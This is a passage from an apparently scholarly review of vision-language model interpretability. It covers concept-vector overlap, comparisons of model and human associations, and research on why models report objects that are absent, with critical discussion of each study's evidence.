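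A model can use an object's position to bind features within a picture and still rely less on word order in text. In the retrieval task, the answer doesn't depend on where an object is in the picture, whereas Cui and colleagues asked about position directly.

### When concept vectors overlap

Even with a working index, a model can confuse objects if their concept vectors overlap. Take two-dimensional vectors of length 1 (the numbers are invented):

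$$v_{\text{red}} = (1, 0) \qquad v_{\text{blue}} = (0, 1) \qquad v_{\text{purple}} = (0.8, 0.6)$$

The cosine between red and blue is 0, between purple and red 0.8, and between purple and blue 0.6. A hidden state that encodes only red, (1, 0), therefore scores 1 for red, 0 for blue and 0.8 for purple. If attention adds the states of a red object and a blue one, the result is (1, 1), which scores 1 for red, 1 for blue and 1.4 for purple, so purple has the highest score even though nothing in the picture is purple.

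Combinations of features cause a similar problem. If the vector for "purple heart" is the sum of a purple vector and a heart vector, then

$$v_{\text{purple star}} + v_{\text{blue heart}} = v_{\text{purple heart}} + v_{\text{blue star}}$$

Both pairs of objects have the same sum, so a model cannot determine from the sum alone which pair is in the picture. It can avoid this problem by keeping the objects at separate positions or labelling them by place.

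In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) measured overlaps between concept vectors in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They estimated each vector by averaging the visual tokens of objects with a given feature and subtracting the overall average. In all three models, the vectors for two coloured objects were more similar if the objects shared a colour or shape.

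They first used steering to check that the vectors affect the models' answers. Each edit replaced a visual token's component along one concept's vector with an equal amount of another concept's vector.

| Steering test | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change an object's colour in a real photograph | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Replace one coloured shape with another | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

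The second, stricter test required the model to report the new shape, stop reporting the old one and still report a third object correctly. Vectors from ordinary trained probes almost always failed in Qwen and Gemma, with 3.7 per cent success on colours, so a direction that separates two colours won't necessarily work.

Savietto and colleagues then asked the models whether a particular object, such as a purple heart, was present among 2 to 40 coloured shapes. They grouped the pictures by the highest cosine similarity between the target's vector and any other shape's vector. Accuracy fell as this similarity increased, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. When the similarity was high, the models missed targets that were present and reported ones that were absent, for example a purple heart in a picture with a purple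 star and a blue heart.

The correlations are between group averages, which makes them look stronger than they would for individual pictures. The number of shapes could also explain part of them, because a picture with 40 shapes is more likely than one with three to contain a close match for the target, and it may be harder to search for other reasons. Comparing pictures with the same number of shapes would remove this problem.

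In a second task, the models had to choose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was closest in colour to a target. A model's confidence correlated more strongly with how far the chosen colour's vector stood out from the others (0.78 to 0.84) than with ordinary distance between hues (0.60 to 0.66). But the vectors were hardly better than hue at predicting which square the model chose. Overlap between the vectors may therefore affect a model's confidence more than its choice.

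The steering tests show that the vectors can change an answer, and the correlations show that errors are more common when vectors overlap. Neither result comes from changing the overlap. To test whether overlap causes the errors, researchers would have to increase the angle between two concept vectors inside the model, leave the picture unchanged and see whether the errors become rarer.

Overlap may also make the model retrieve the wrong place. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) reports that in a similar search task, attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Assouel and colleagues found that position IDs were less accurate when the objects in a picture shared many features. If a model searching for a purple heart attends to a purple star, it will retrieve the star's place, and later layers will read features from the wrong object.

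## Do the associations match human ones?

A person looking at a photograph of an empty beach may well think of surfboards. Vision-language models learned from photographs that people took and sentences that people wrote, so their associations might resemble ours, and several studies do report "human-like" representations. But those reports draw on different kinds of human data:

| Human data | What people do | What it measures | What researchers took from the models |
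| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity judgements | Rate two pictures, or pick the odd one out of three | How alike things seem, for whatever reason | Mostly answers, sometimes one late layer of a vision encoder |
| Property norms | List or rate an object's properties | Typical properties, such as "tastes sweet" | Last layer of vision encoders, word vectors of text-only models |
| Free associations | Give the first words a cue brings to mind | Which concepts a cue evokes | Every layer, but only in text-only models |
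| Brain responses | Look at pictures or read words in a scanner | Which concepts produce similar brain activity | Every layer of the language model, one late layer of vision encoders |

Free association is closest to the beach example, because it's the only one of these tasks that involves naming what a thing brings to mind. It also has the least evidence from vision-language models.

### Similarity judgements

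The THINGS project used an odd-one-out task to collect judgements about 1,854 kinds of object. Participants saw photographs of three objects and picked the one least similar to the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object changes what counts as similar. Tomato and milk may go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when the third object is wine.

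The human data now consist of 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 participants. To run the same test on a model, *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) takes the model's vectors for the three images and computes the dot product of each pair. The pair with the highest dot product is treated as the most similar, and the remaining image is the odd one out. Random guessing would match the human choice a third of the time.

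In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2025) measured similarities between objects from models' answers instead of their vectors. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from text-only and multimodal models and used them to describe each object by 66 numbers. These dimensions were interpretable, and the similarities between objects matched activity patterns in brain areas that respond to bodies, places and faces. Because the numbers summarise answers, they can't show at which layer a similarity arose, or why a model paired two objects. For example, a model that picks a hammer as the odd one out from coffee, a mug and a hammer may have used the scene that coffee and mugs share or a broad category such as kitchen things.

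Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked whether people and models judge similarity along the same dimensions. The researchers had VLMs rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs from 1 to 9. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space where similar rocks lie close together, and rotated and rescaled that space to fit the human one. GPT-4o's dimensions correlated at 0.93 with lightness, 0.91 with shininess and 0.86 with grain size, but only 0.32 with red–green hue. The correlation for hue rose to 0.80 with ten dimensions, so GPT-4o's ratings did contain information about hue.

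They also used each space to predict how people had sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories. In the standard model they used, the probability of putting rock *i* in category *J* depends on its distance *d* from the known examples of that category:

$$P(J \mid i) \propto \Big(\sum_{j \in J} e^{-c\, d_{ij}}\Big)^{\gamma}$$

apart from a small allowance for guessing. The parameters *c* and *γ* control how quickly similarity fades with distance and how decisively people choose.

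| Source of the space | Average correlation with human dimensions | Variance in people's choices explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 89.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 86.0% |
| Human similarity ratings | – | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.76 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 74.4% |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 0.54 | 55.0% |

Two models predicted people's choices better than people's own similarity ratings did. Most pairs had ratings from only one or two people, so the human space is noisy, which helps explain this result. Adding five more rated dimensions and letting their weights vary almost closed the gap (92.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 92.1 for the human ratings). Qwen2.5-VL matched the human dimensions about as well as GPT-4o did, but predicted people's choices much worse.

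Sanders and colleagues note that a matching geometry does not explain the mechanism behind it. Rocks are also a poor test of associations, since little connects two rocks except how they look.

### Property norms

Property norms record what people say when they describe an object, such as that a rose is red, smells sweet and is a flower. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) tested whether linear probes can predict such properties from a model's vectors. People often leave out obvious properties, so the original norms record that tigers have teeth but not that cats do. To fill these gaps, the researchers asked GPT-4o to judge 278 properties for all 1,854 THINGS objects. This raised the number of objects labelled as tasting good from 28 to 335. GPT-4o reproduced 94 to 100 per cent of the human entries for each of the ten properties they checked, but many of the labels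 now come from a model, which weakens the comparison with people.

For vision encoders, they averaged the last-layer vectors across each object's photographs. They trained one probe per property and tested it on objects that were not in its training data. The score is F1 minus the F1 expected from guessing.

| Model | Training data | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP with random weights | None | 15.4 |
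| GloVe, older word vectors | Text | 39.1 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 44.5 |
| Encoder of LLaVA-1.5 | Images and text | 45.0 |
| Encoder of Qwen2.5-VL | Images and text | 46.8 |
| Swin-V2 | Images | 47.0 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 48.4 |
| Gemma 2B | Text | 49.8 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 50.1 |

Swin-V2, which was trained without captions, scored almost as well as CLIP. Vision encoders did well even on properties that a photograph doesn't show, such as an object's function.

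Broad categories may explain much of this. Nearly everything that tastes good is food, so a probe that detects food will predict "tastes good" without any information about taste. The link between food and taste may exist only in the probe, as with the grey bananas. For CLIP, Oneata and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between a probe's success on a property and the degree to which the objects with that property belonged to one category.

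In a second dataset, people rated 155 concepts for aspects of experience such as brightness and pain. The text-only models Gemma and DeBERTa made the smallest errors on it. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about text-only models in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, which used about 4,442 words. Both results could be true, because a probe fitted to human ratings may recover sensory information that a model does not otherwise use.

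For LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, the probes covered only the vision encoder, so the scores tell us nothing about the language model's layers.

### Free associations

In a free-association task, people see a cue word such as "beach" and give the first words that come to mind. Free-association norms record how often each response follows each cue. The English norms of the Small World of Words project cover more than 12,000 cues.

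In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave this task to eight text-only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each model's associations with its own hidden states, not with human norms. Each model responded to each of 5,000 nouns 126 times, giving five associated words each time. In a second task, the model chose the two words most related to each noun from each of 313 sets of 16, which together covered all the other nouns.

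The researchers counted the responses to each cue and reweighted the counts to reduce the influence of words that are common responses to everything:

$$\text{weight}(c, r) = \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{P(c, r)}{P(c)\,P(r)}\right)$$

The fraction is the lift of response *r* for cue *c*. Two cues count as similar if their weighted responses are similar. Representational similarity analysis compared these similarities with the similarities between the cues' hidden states at every layer.

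Averaged over layers and models, the correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. FastText, an older set of word vectors from outside the models, reached 0.20. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the low free-association correlation to the data, because open-ended answers to different cues rarely overlap. The measure also captures associations only indirectly. If a model answers "surfboard" to "beach", "beach" becomes more similar to other cues that get the same answer, but the analysis does not test whether "surfboard" is active in the hidden state for "beach".

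The best layer for forced choice depended on how the researchers obtained the hidden states. The match was closest at about 30 per cent of the network's depth when they used a prompt that focused on the single word, and at about 72 per cent when they averaged over 50 ordinary sentences containing the word. A claim that associations are in the "middle layers" is therefore ambiguous unless it includes the method.

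An equivalent test on the middle layers of a VLM is hard to find, and there may not be one yet. It would be fairly simple to run. People would look at photographs and give the first words that come to mind, and researchers would discard words for things visible in the picture. For photograph *x* and layer *l*, they could then compute

$$A^l(x) = \text{Spearman}_w\Big(\text{share of people who answer } w,\;\; s_x^l(w) - \bar{s}^{\,l}(w)\Big)$$

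where *s* is a lens score for word *w* and $\bar{s}$ is its average over other photographs. Subtracting the average removes words that the lens ranks highly for any image. If *A* rose in the middle layers, people and the model would be associating similar absent things with the same picture.

### Brain responses

*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, Kloots and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with fMRI scans of 16 people thinking about the meanings of 180 words. Each word appeared in six sentences or with six pictures. The models received the same material, except that text-only models received just the word in the picture condition. The study used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between words in each model with those in two brain networks, one for language and one for vision.

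The correlations for sentences were low, at most 0.10. They were higher for pictures, partly because participants' brain responses to pictures were more alike. The table shows some of the picture results, each from the model's best layer.

| Model | Type | Language network | Visual network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VisualBERT | Vision-language encoder | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| LXMERT | Vision-language encoder | 0.33 | 0.29 |
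| LLaVA-NeXT | Generative VLM | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| IDEFICS2 | Generative VLM | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 | Text only | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Mistral | Text only | 0.04 | 0.05 |

VisualBERT and LXMERT, both from 2019, use attention to relate words to the output of an object detector, and they aligned better with brain activity than the generative VLMs did. CLIP aligned slightly better than either in the language network. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that training to predict the next word favours producing text over representing single words. But the models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the cause is uncertain. VisualBERT's correlation with the visual network was highest at its first layer and fell to 0.36 by the last, so much of that match may come from the detector's visual features, before VisualBERT has processed them much.

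To test whether the extra alignment in the picture condition came simply from having the picture, the researchers gave the VLMs only the words and compared them with the same brain data. Alignment fell sharply for CLIP, VisualBERT and LLaVA-NeXT but hardly changed for LXMERT and IDEFICS2. In the visual network, LLaVA-NeXT without pictures aligned less well than Llama 3, the text-only model inside it. So visual training seems to have given some models more human-like concepts, while others depend on being given the picture.

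The other ablation used the sentence condition to find out how much of a VLM's alignment came from its language model. If *x* holds the distances between words in the text-only model and *y* those in the VLM, the researchers fitted a straight line and kept the remainder:

$$r_i = y_i - (a + b\,x_i)$$

They then correlated *r* with the distances in the brain data. Removing the shared part significantly changed alignment with the language network only for IDEFICS2, but it reduced alignment with the visual network for both generative VLMs. Part of what matched visual brain activity was therefore already in Mistral and Llama 3 before any training on images.

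The results for each layer offer little support for human-like structure in the models' middle layers. With pictures, IDEFICS2 matched the brain's language network best at layer 27 of 33 (counting the input) and LLaVA-NeXT at layer 31. Around layers 16 to 20, the correlations were near zero for LLaVA-NeXT and negative for IDEFICS2. The measure may be partly responsible for this dip, because cosine distances can depend heavily on a few directions that all hidden states share. Schiekiera and colleagues subtracted the average state first for this reason. Repeating the fMRI comparison with that correction would show whether the dip is real.

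Human vision may depend on language. *Language modulates vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared brain responses to pictures with the final pooling layers of three models: CLIP, a ResNet trained on category labels, and MoCo, which learned from images alone. CLIP explained activity in the visual cortex that the other two did not, mostly on the left side, where most people's language areas are. Among 33 stroke patients, those with more damage to the pathway between the visual cortex and a language area had brain responses that matched CLIP less closely and MoCo more closely. These patients may also differ in other ways, but the finding is better evidence that CLIP's advantage is related to language than a correlation in healthy people would be.

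### What a similar geometry leaves open

Most of these comparisons produce a single correlation over a great many pairs, very few of which are objects associated through a shared scene. The 1,854 THINGS objects form about 1.7 million pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that each object is strongly associated with ten others, as a beach is with a surfboard. That makes 9,270 pairs, or 0.54 per cent of the total. If a model ranked all of these pairs as the least similar instead of the most similar, but otherwise agreed perfectly with people, the rank correlation would fall only from 1 to about 0.97.

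Distances also don't capture the direction of an association. The cosine similarity between "surfboard" and "beach" is the same whichever word comes first, but a person who hears "surfboard" may well answer "beach", while a person who hears "beach" is more likely to answer "sand" or "sea". If a model had learned only the link from surfboards to beaches, the two words could still be close in its embedding space, even though an image of an empty beach would not activate "surfboard".

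The order in which associations form is even harder to compare. Two systems can end with the same distances between concepts even if only one of them kept duck and rabbit active together along the way. The fMRI study also averaged six presentations of each word, which hides this difference. fMRI measures changes in blood flow that take seconds, too slow to separate an early association from a later one. Recordings of electrical activity could follow a person's response to a picture over milliseconds, but a model's layers don't measure time, so researchers would still have to show that the same concepts appear in the same order in the model and the person.

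### Associations that people don't seem to share

Testing particular associations avoids some of these problems, and it has turned up some odd ones. Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Heart Means Recursion*, gave three models a simple programming task, listing the entries of a tree-shaped data structure in order. A program can do this by recursion, in which a function calls itself, or by iteration, which uses a loop. The prompt included a picture of a coloured shape and told the model to look at it. The researchers sampled 20 solutions per picture and measured

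$$\Delta P = P(\text{recursion} \mid \text{picture}) - P(\text{recursion})$$

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never used recursion without a picture and always used it with a red heart. Across 12 colours, hearts raised the rate by an average of 79 percentage points in Claude Opus 4.7 and 54 in GPT-5.4. Triangles and circles also had large effects in Claude Opus 4.7, but branching arrows, which look more like a function splitting a problem into parts, did not. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, a yellow tick raised the rate from 40 per cent without a picture to 90 per cent.

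Random noise and ordinary photographs had almost no effect, and shuffling a shape's pixels or turning it on its side weakened the effect considerably. The effects of captions such as "an image of a yellow heart" correlated only weakly with those of the pictures (between −0.05 and 0.31), so the word "heart" is unlikely to explain the pictures' effects. Hearts also shifted Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 towards recursion on other programming problems.

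It's less clear that a heart stands for recursion inside these models. When the researchers inserted the shapes without mentioning them, the effects were again large, but mostly for different shapes (correlations of 0.18 or less). A heart could also lead to recursion indirectly, by encouraging an elegant style in general. It made all three models write more poetically, and programmers often call recursion elegant. Tartaglini and colleagues measured only outputs and suggest looking for the mechanism in open models.

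When asked directly whether each shape meant recursion or iteration, the models gave answers that correlated only weakly with the shapes' effects on their behaviour (0.22 to 0.31). Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed the shape as irrelevant in 71.5 per cent of its reasoning traces for shapes that changed its behaviour. That figure is a little doubtful because the researchers counted any change of at least 10 percentage points as an effect, and 10 points is only two answers out of 20, which could easily be chance.

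Seven people also judged what the most effective shapes meant, and about 36 per cent of their judgements matched the effect on the models. Only about a third linked hearts with recursion. The sample is tiny, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because it sets people's explicit interpretations against the models' behaviour, which the models' own explicit interpretations didn't match either. A closer comparison would be to show hearts to programmers while they write code.

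Faces in everyday objects allow a comparison with many more human judgements. People easily see faces in objects such as electrical sockets, an effect called pareidolia, and they usually read them as animals, cartoon characters or something else non-human. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, asked six vision models to classify such faces as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. They also tested three controls for 400 faces that people had read as non-human: another part of the same photograph, the face region cut into tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of the region's average colour. If the answer "human" depends on the face, it should be less common for all three controls.

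| Model | Face region | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| ViT trained on images only | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL answered "human" about equally often for the face regions, but only LLaVA-1.5 was responding to the face. Qwen2-VL also answered "human" without an image, so its answer came from the language prior. In LLaVA-1.5, something that looks like a face seems to evoke "human", even when people see an animal.

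Chen, Soydaner and Saunders suggest that the models learned the word "face" from captions in which nearly every face belongs to a person. The image-only ViT rarely answered "human", which fits this explanation. But it classified each region by comparing it with other regions that people had already labelled, and those labels would have made its answers more like people's.

The results depended heavily on how the categories were worded. The prompt behind the results in the table described each category, for example "a human face" for "human" and "an animal face" for "animal". With the category names alone, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for only 11.0 per cent of the face regions and 16.8 per cent of the backgrounds, so a face no longer made that answer more likely. CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled fewer shuffled regions as human when the researchers gave each category several descriptions and described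 "other" as concrete things such as textures. It then chose "human" for 35.5 per cent of the face regions, 19.8 per cent of the shuffled ones and none of the plain patches. Much of its earlier tendency to label shuffled regions as human had come from the lack of a better option.

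## Do associations make models report objects that are absent?

The best current models still misread some simple images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score on that stricter measure, 92.4 per cent, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

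These rates don't carry over to ordinary images, because each group of questions was developed from one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. They also don't measure association separately from other causes of error. When asked how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them, a model may answer wrongly because it associates coffee with steam or because it counts badly.

### What would show that an association is the cause

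Suppose a model reports a tennis ball in a photograph of a player with a racket and no ball. To find out whether the racket is responsible, researchers could replace it with an umbrella, leave the rest of the image alone and ask again:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{reports a ball} \mid \text{racket}) - P(\text{reports a ball} \mid \text{umbrella})$$

Two more tests are needed to trace the effect inside the model. Replacing the racket should weaken the internal signal for a ball, and removing that signal should stop the model from reporting a ball that is absent.

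### Replacing the companion

*Causal-HalBench* applies the image test on a large scale. In its main example, a person on skis becomes a bear on skis. The benchmark then tests whether the model reports skis (still there), a bear (new) and a snowboard (never there, but often appears with people in the photographs).

Its creators started from 757 MSCOCO photographs. For each edit, Gemini picked a replacement from the objects that least often appear with one of the remaining objects, and an image generator painted it in. After discarding bad edits by hand, they had 1,387 edited images. With *X* for the originals and *X′* for the edited versions, they defined three measures:

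$$\text{AAC} = \text{Acc}(X', \text{absent}) - \text{Acc}(X, \text{absent})$$

$$\text{CAC} = \text{Acc}(X, \text{remaining}) - \text{Acc}(X', \text{remaining}) \qquad \text{CHR} = 1 - \text{Acc}(X', \text{new})$$

Only AAC directly tests whether a companion causes false reports. CAC measures how many more of the remaining objects the model misses after the edit, and CHR is the share of new objects it misses. The table converts the accuracies for absent objects into false reports.

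| Model | False reports, original | False reports, edited | AAC | CAC | CHR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8% | 14.6% | 10.2 | 5.4 | 7.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6% | 20.5% | 7.1 | 2.8 | 29.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 21.9% | 19.1% | 2.8 | 3.2 | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% | 7.5% | 1.5 | 3.6 | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9% | 17.8% | 1.1 | 4.5 | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 27.3% |
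| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.3% | 6.0% | 0.3 | 3.8 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6% | 12.3% | 0.3 | 8.1 | 21.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2% | 5.0% | 0.2 | 3.6 | 14.4% |

False reports fell in all nine models, as expected if associations cause them. They fell by about two fifths in Kimi-VL and a quarter in InternVL2.5. In the last four models, the drop was at most 14 answers out of 2,774, which could easily be chance. Most false reports remained after the edit in every model. Some of these may still come from associations, because the skis and the snow are still in the picture and both are associated with snowboards.

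A general shift towards "no" could produce the same pattern. After the edit, every model also answered "no" more often about objects that were still there, perhaps because the edit had damaged them or made the whole image look odd. Asking about an absent object unrelated to the person, such as a toaster, would help separate the two explanations. If false reports of toasters fell as much as false reports of snowboards, the person's absence would not explain the drop.

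*Causal-HalBench* suggests that newer models may be more susceptible to these associations and gives Qwen2.5-VL as an example, but that model's AAC is only 0.5 and its CAC is the lowest of all. It missed 27.3 per cent of the new objects, but it also missed 30 per cent of the objects it was asked about in the unedited photographs, so the unusual combinations can't be the main problem.

They also asked seven of the models for short descriptions. All seven invented objects more often on the edited images than on the full set. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, did so in 38.8 per cent of its descriptions of the edited images and 29.0 per cent of those for the full set. They scored the descriptions with CHAIR, which penalises a model equally for calling the bear a person and for adding a snowboard.

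### Suppressing features in the encoder

In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for false signals inside LLaVA-1.5. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the output of the model's vision encoder, then examined which features were active on images the model got wrong.

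LLaVA-1.5 described a black apple in a bowl of fruit as red, and a feature for red strawberries was unusually active. Suppressing that feature or amplifying two apple features changed the answer to "black". In another image, a tennis player swings a racket on a clay court with no ball in sight, but the model described a ball in the air near the racket. After the researchers suppressed a tennis-ball feature, the model answered "no" when asked whether there was a ball. Suppressing a fork feature had the same effect for a table of food without a fork, as did suppressing a dog feature for a partly hidden sheep.

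The ball and the fork seem to come from associations between objects that share a scene. The dog may come from visual likeness, since only part of the sheep is visible. If the fruit bowl also contains red fruit, the model may have bound that colour to the wrong object, the apple. In earlier work, the same group found that when LLaVA-1.5 described a black apple, "red" overtook "black" in the last two layers of the language model. The same error could explain both findings if the encoder supplies evidence for red and "red" then overtakes the correct colour in the late layers.

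Each case is a single image, and none establishes what activated the feature. To find out for the tennis ball, the researchers would also have to remove the racket from the image and check whether the feature became less active.

The strength of the intervention is another problem. For the sheep, they set the dog feature to −10, although the autoencoder never produces a negative activation. That may be enough to make the model report no dog even when a photograph contains one, so testing such a photograph would be a useful control.

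A larger experiment used POPE's random set, where half the questions concern objects that are present. The researchers set groups of features to zero in LLaVA-1.5:

| Features set to zero | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.63% | 84.99% |
| Active on every image | 84.68% | 85.08% |
| Specific to the image | 63.08% | 57.36% |
| Random, outside the 20 strongest | 84.31% | 84.65% |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that image-specific features are the main drivers of hallucination, but the added errors were mostly failures to recognise objects that were present. We calculate from accuracy and F1 that recognition of present objects fell from about 87 to 50 per cent, while false reports of absent objects rose only from about 18 to 24 per cent.

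Their correction method, contrastive neuron steering, compares the features *z* for an image with those for a noisy copy:

$$\tilde{z} = z(\text{image}) + \lambda\,\big(z(\text{image}) - z(\text{noisy copy})\big)$$

The method strengthens features that noise weakens and reduces those that noise creates. It leaves the few features active on every image unchanged. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 55.1 to 51.2 per cent. POPE accuracy rose by 3.1 points on the random set and 3.3 on the adversarial set.

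Like *Causal-LLaVA*, contrastive neuron steering showed no clear extra gain on the adversarial set's questions about objects that often appear with those in the image. The method doesn't single out features for associated objects, so its success is better evidence that clearer visual features reduce errors in general.

### Mixed information in the middle layers

False reports might also arise in the language model, even when the encoder's features are good. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024; CVPR 2025) proposes that the language model's middle layers mix information from several objects.

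They had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 2,000 photographs, which gave them 4,397 words for real objects and 1,842 for invented ones. For each word *k*, they added up the attention *A* that went to the visual tokens *i*, averaged it over the *H* attention heads and summed it over layers 5 to 18:

$$\text{SVAR}_{5\text{–}18}(k) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{l=5}^{18} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i} A^{l,h}_{k,i}$$

If the image received 20 per cent of the attention in every head of these 14 layers, the score would be 2.8. Invented objects scored lower than real ones on average. The score separated the two with an AUROC of about 74 per cent, almost 9 points better than the internal-confidence score of Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues.

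In this account, layers 5 to 18 collect visual information at the position that will produce the object's name. When LLaVA correctly wrote "bus", the heads in these layers attended to the bus. When it wrote "people" though none were in the picture, different heads attended to different objects, so that position may have received a weak mixture of information. Layers 19 to 26 then process this mixture and can produce the name of an object that isn't in the picture.

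This partly resembles the hypothesis that concepts are active together before one dominates, but here the mixed information comes from objects that are in the image. The account doesn't explain why a mixture of street objects should become "people" rather than "elephant". A learned association could explain this, and so could overlapping concept vectors.

The evidence for mixing is a set of attention maps for selected examples, and Jiang and colleagues describe the mixing as speculation. The finding that invented objects get lower attention is based on far more data, but position in the caption could explain part of the difference. LLaVA tends to invent objects later in a caption, when more text competes with the image for attention. Comparing real and invented objects at the same position would remove this problem. The supplement to *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*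 (2025) says the score may work less well in models such as Shikra, where attention to the image is very high in nearly every layer.

To test whether attention in these layers matters, the researchers changed the raw attention scores *S* before the softmax. They raised the score for each visual token by an amount that depended on its average across heads:

$$S^{l,h}_{k,i} \leftarrow S^{l,h}_{k,i} + \frac{\alpha}{H} \sum_{h'=1}^{H} \big| S^{l,h'}_{k,i} \big|$$

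| Layers changed in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions with an invented object | Share of mentioned objects that were invented | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.0% | 15.6% | 76.7 |
| 0–4 | 31.0% | 10.4% | 77.1 |
| 5–18 | 25.0% | 6.7% | 76.1 |
| 19–26 | 53.4% | 14.3% | 77.5 |
| 27–31 | 53.4% | 15.7% | 77.2 |

Attention to the image therefore affects how many absent objects LLaVA reports, and the effect comes from the first 19 layers. The good result for layers 0 to 4 fits poorly with the mixing account, in which the problem arises in later layers.

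The method also combines two changes, increasing attention to the image and making the heads agree more. An older method that only increases attention within each head lowered the share of captions with an invented object to 26.6 per cent in LLaVA-1.5, so agreement between the heads seems to add little there. Agreement may matter more in Shikra, where the share was 45.8 per cent with the older method and 23.8 per cent with the new one.

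### Equal attention to real and invented objects

A later paper, *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, CVPR 2026), challenges the idea that models invent objects because they pay too little attention to the image. When LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 photographs, its attention to the image while producing an object's name was strongest in layers 20 to 27, and was about equally strong for real and invented objects. The supplement reports the same for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, in somewhat different layers.

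This result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, which came from layers 5 to 18. Attention could be weaker for invented objects than for real ones while the model gathers visual information, and equally strong later. But *Same Attention, Different Truths* is evidence against the broader claim that models invent objects because they hardly attend to the image.

Wang and colleagues then used the logit lens to read the patches that received the most attention. When LLaVA correctly named a suitcase, these patches decoded as pieces of words such as "suitcase" and "luggage". When it invented a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch of ground that did not decode as a phone. They then detected invented objects by checking whether the patches matched the word, which gave an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the attention score over layers 5 to 18.

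The researchers also hid the most-attended patches and had the model describe the image again. They attributed the invented object to visual uncertainty if it disappeared from the new description, and to a contextual prior, meaning an expectation based on what usually goes together, if it remained. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, about twice as many cases were attributed to visual uncertainty as to contextual priors.

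In the first group, the model had usually attended to something that could be mistaken for the object it reported. It reported a handbag while attending to folds of clothing, and a bicycle while attending to distant grass. In the second group, it reported a microwave in a kitchen while attending to a patch that decoded as "vent". When the researchers hid that patch, the model attended to another part of the image and still reported a microwave. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to attend to some part of the image before naming any object, even when associations have largely determined the name.

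*Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) supports the idea of confusable regions. It reports that removing about 1.5 per cent of the image tokens largely prevents the hallucination. In LLaVA-1.5, that would be about 9 of 576 tokens.

However, an object can disappear from a new description for other reasons. In the bicycle example, the second description was shorter and also omitted a parked car that the first had mentioned. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen patches would show how often invented objects disappear anyway.

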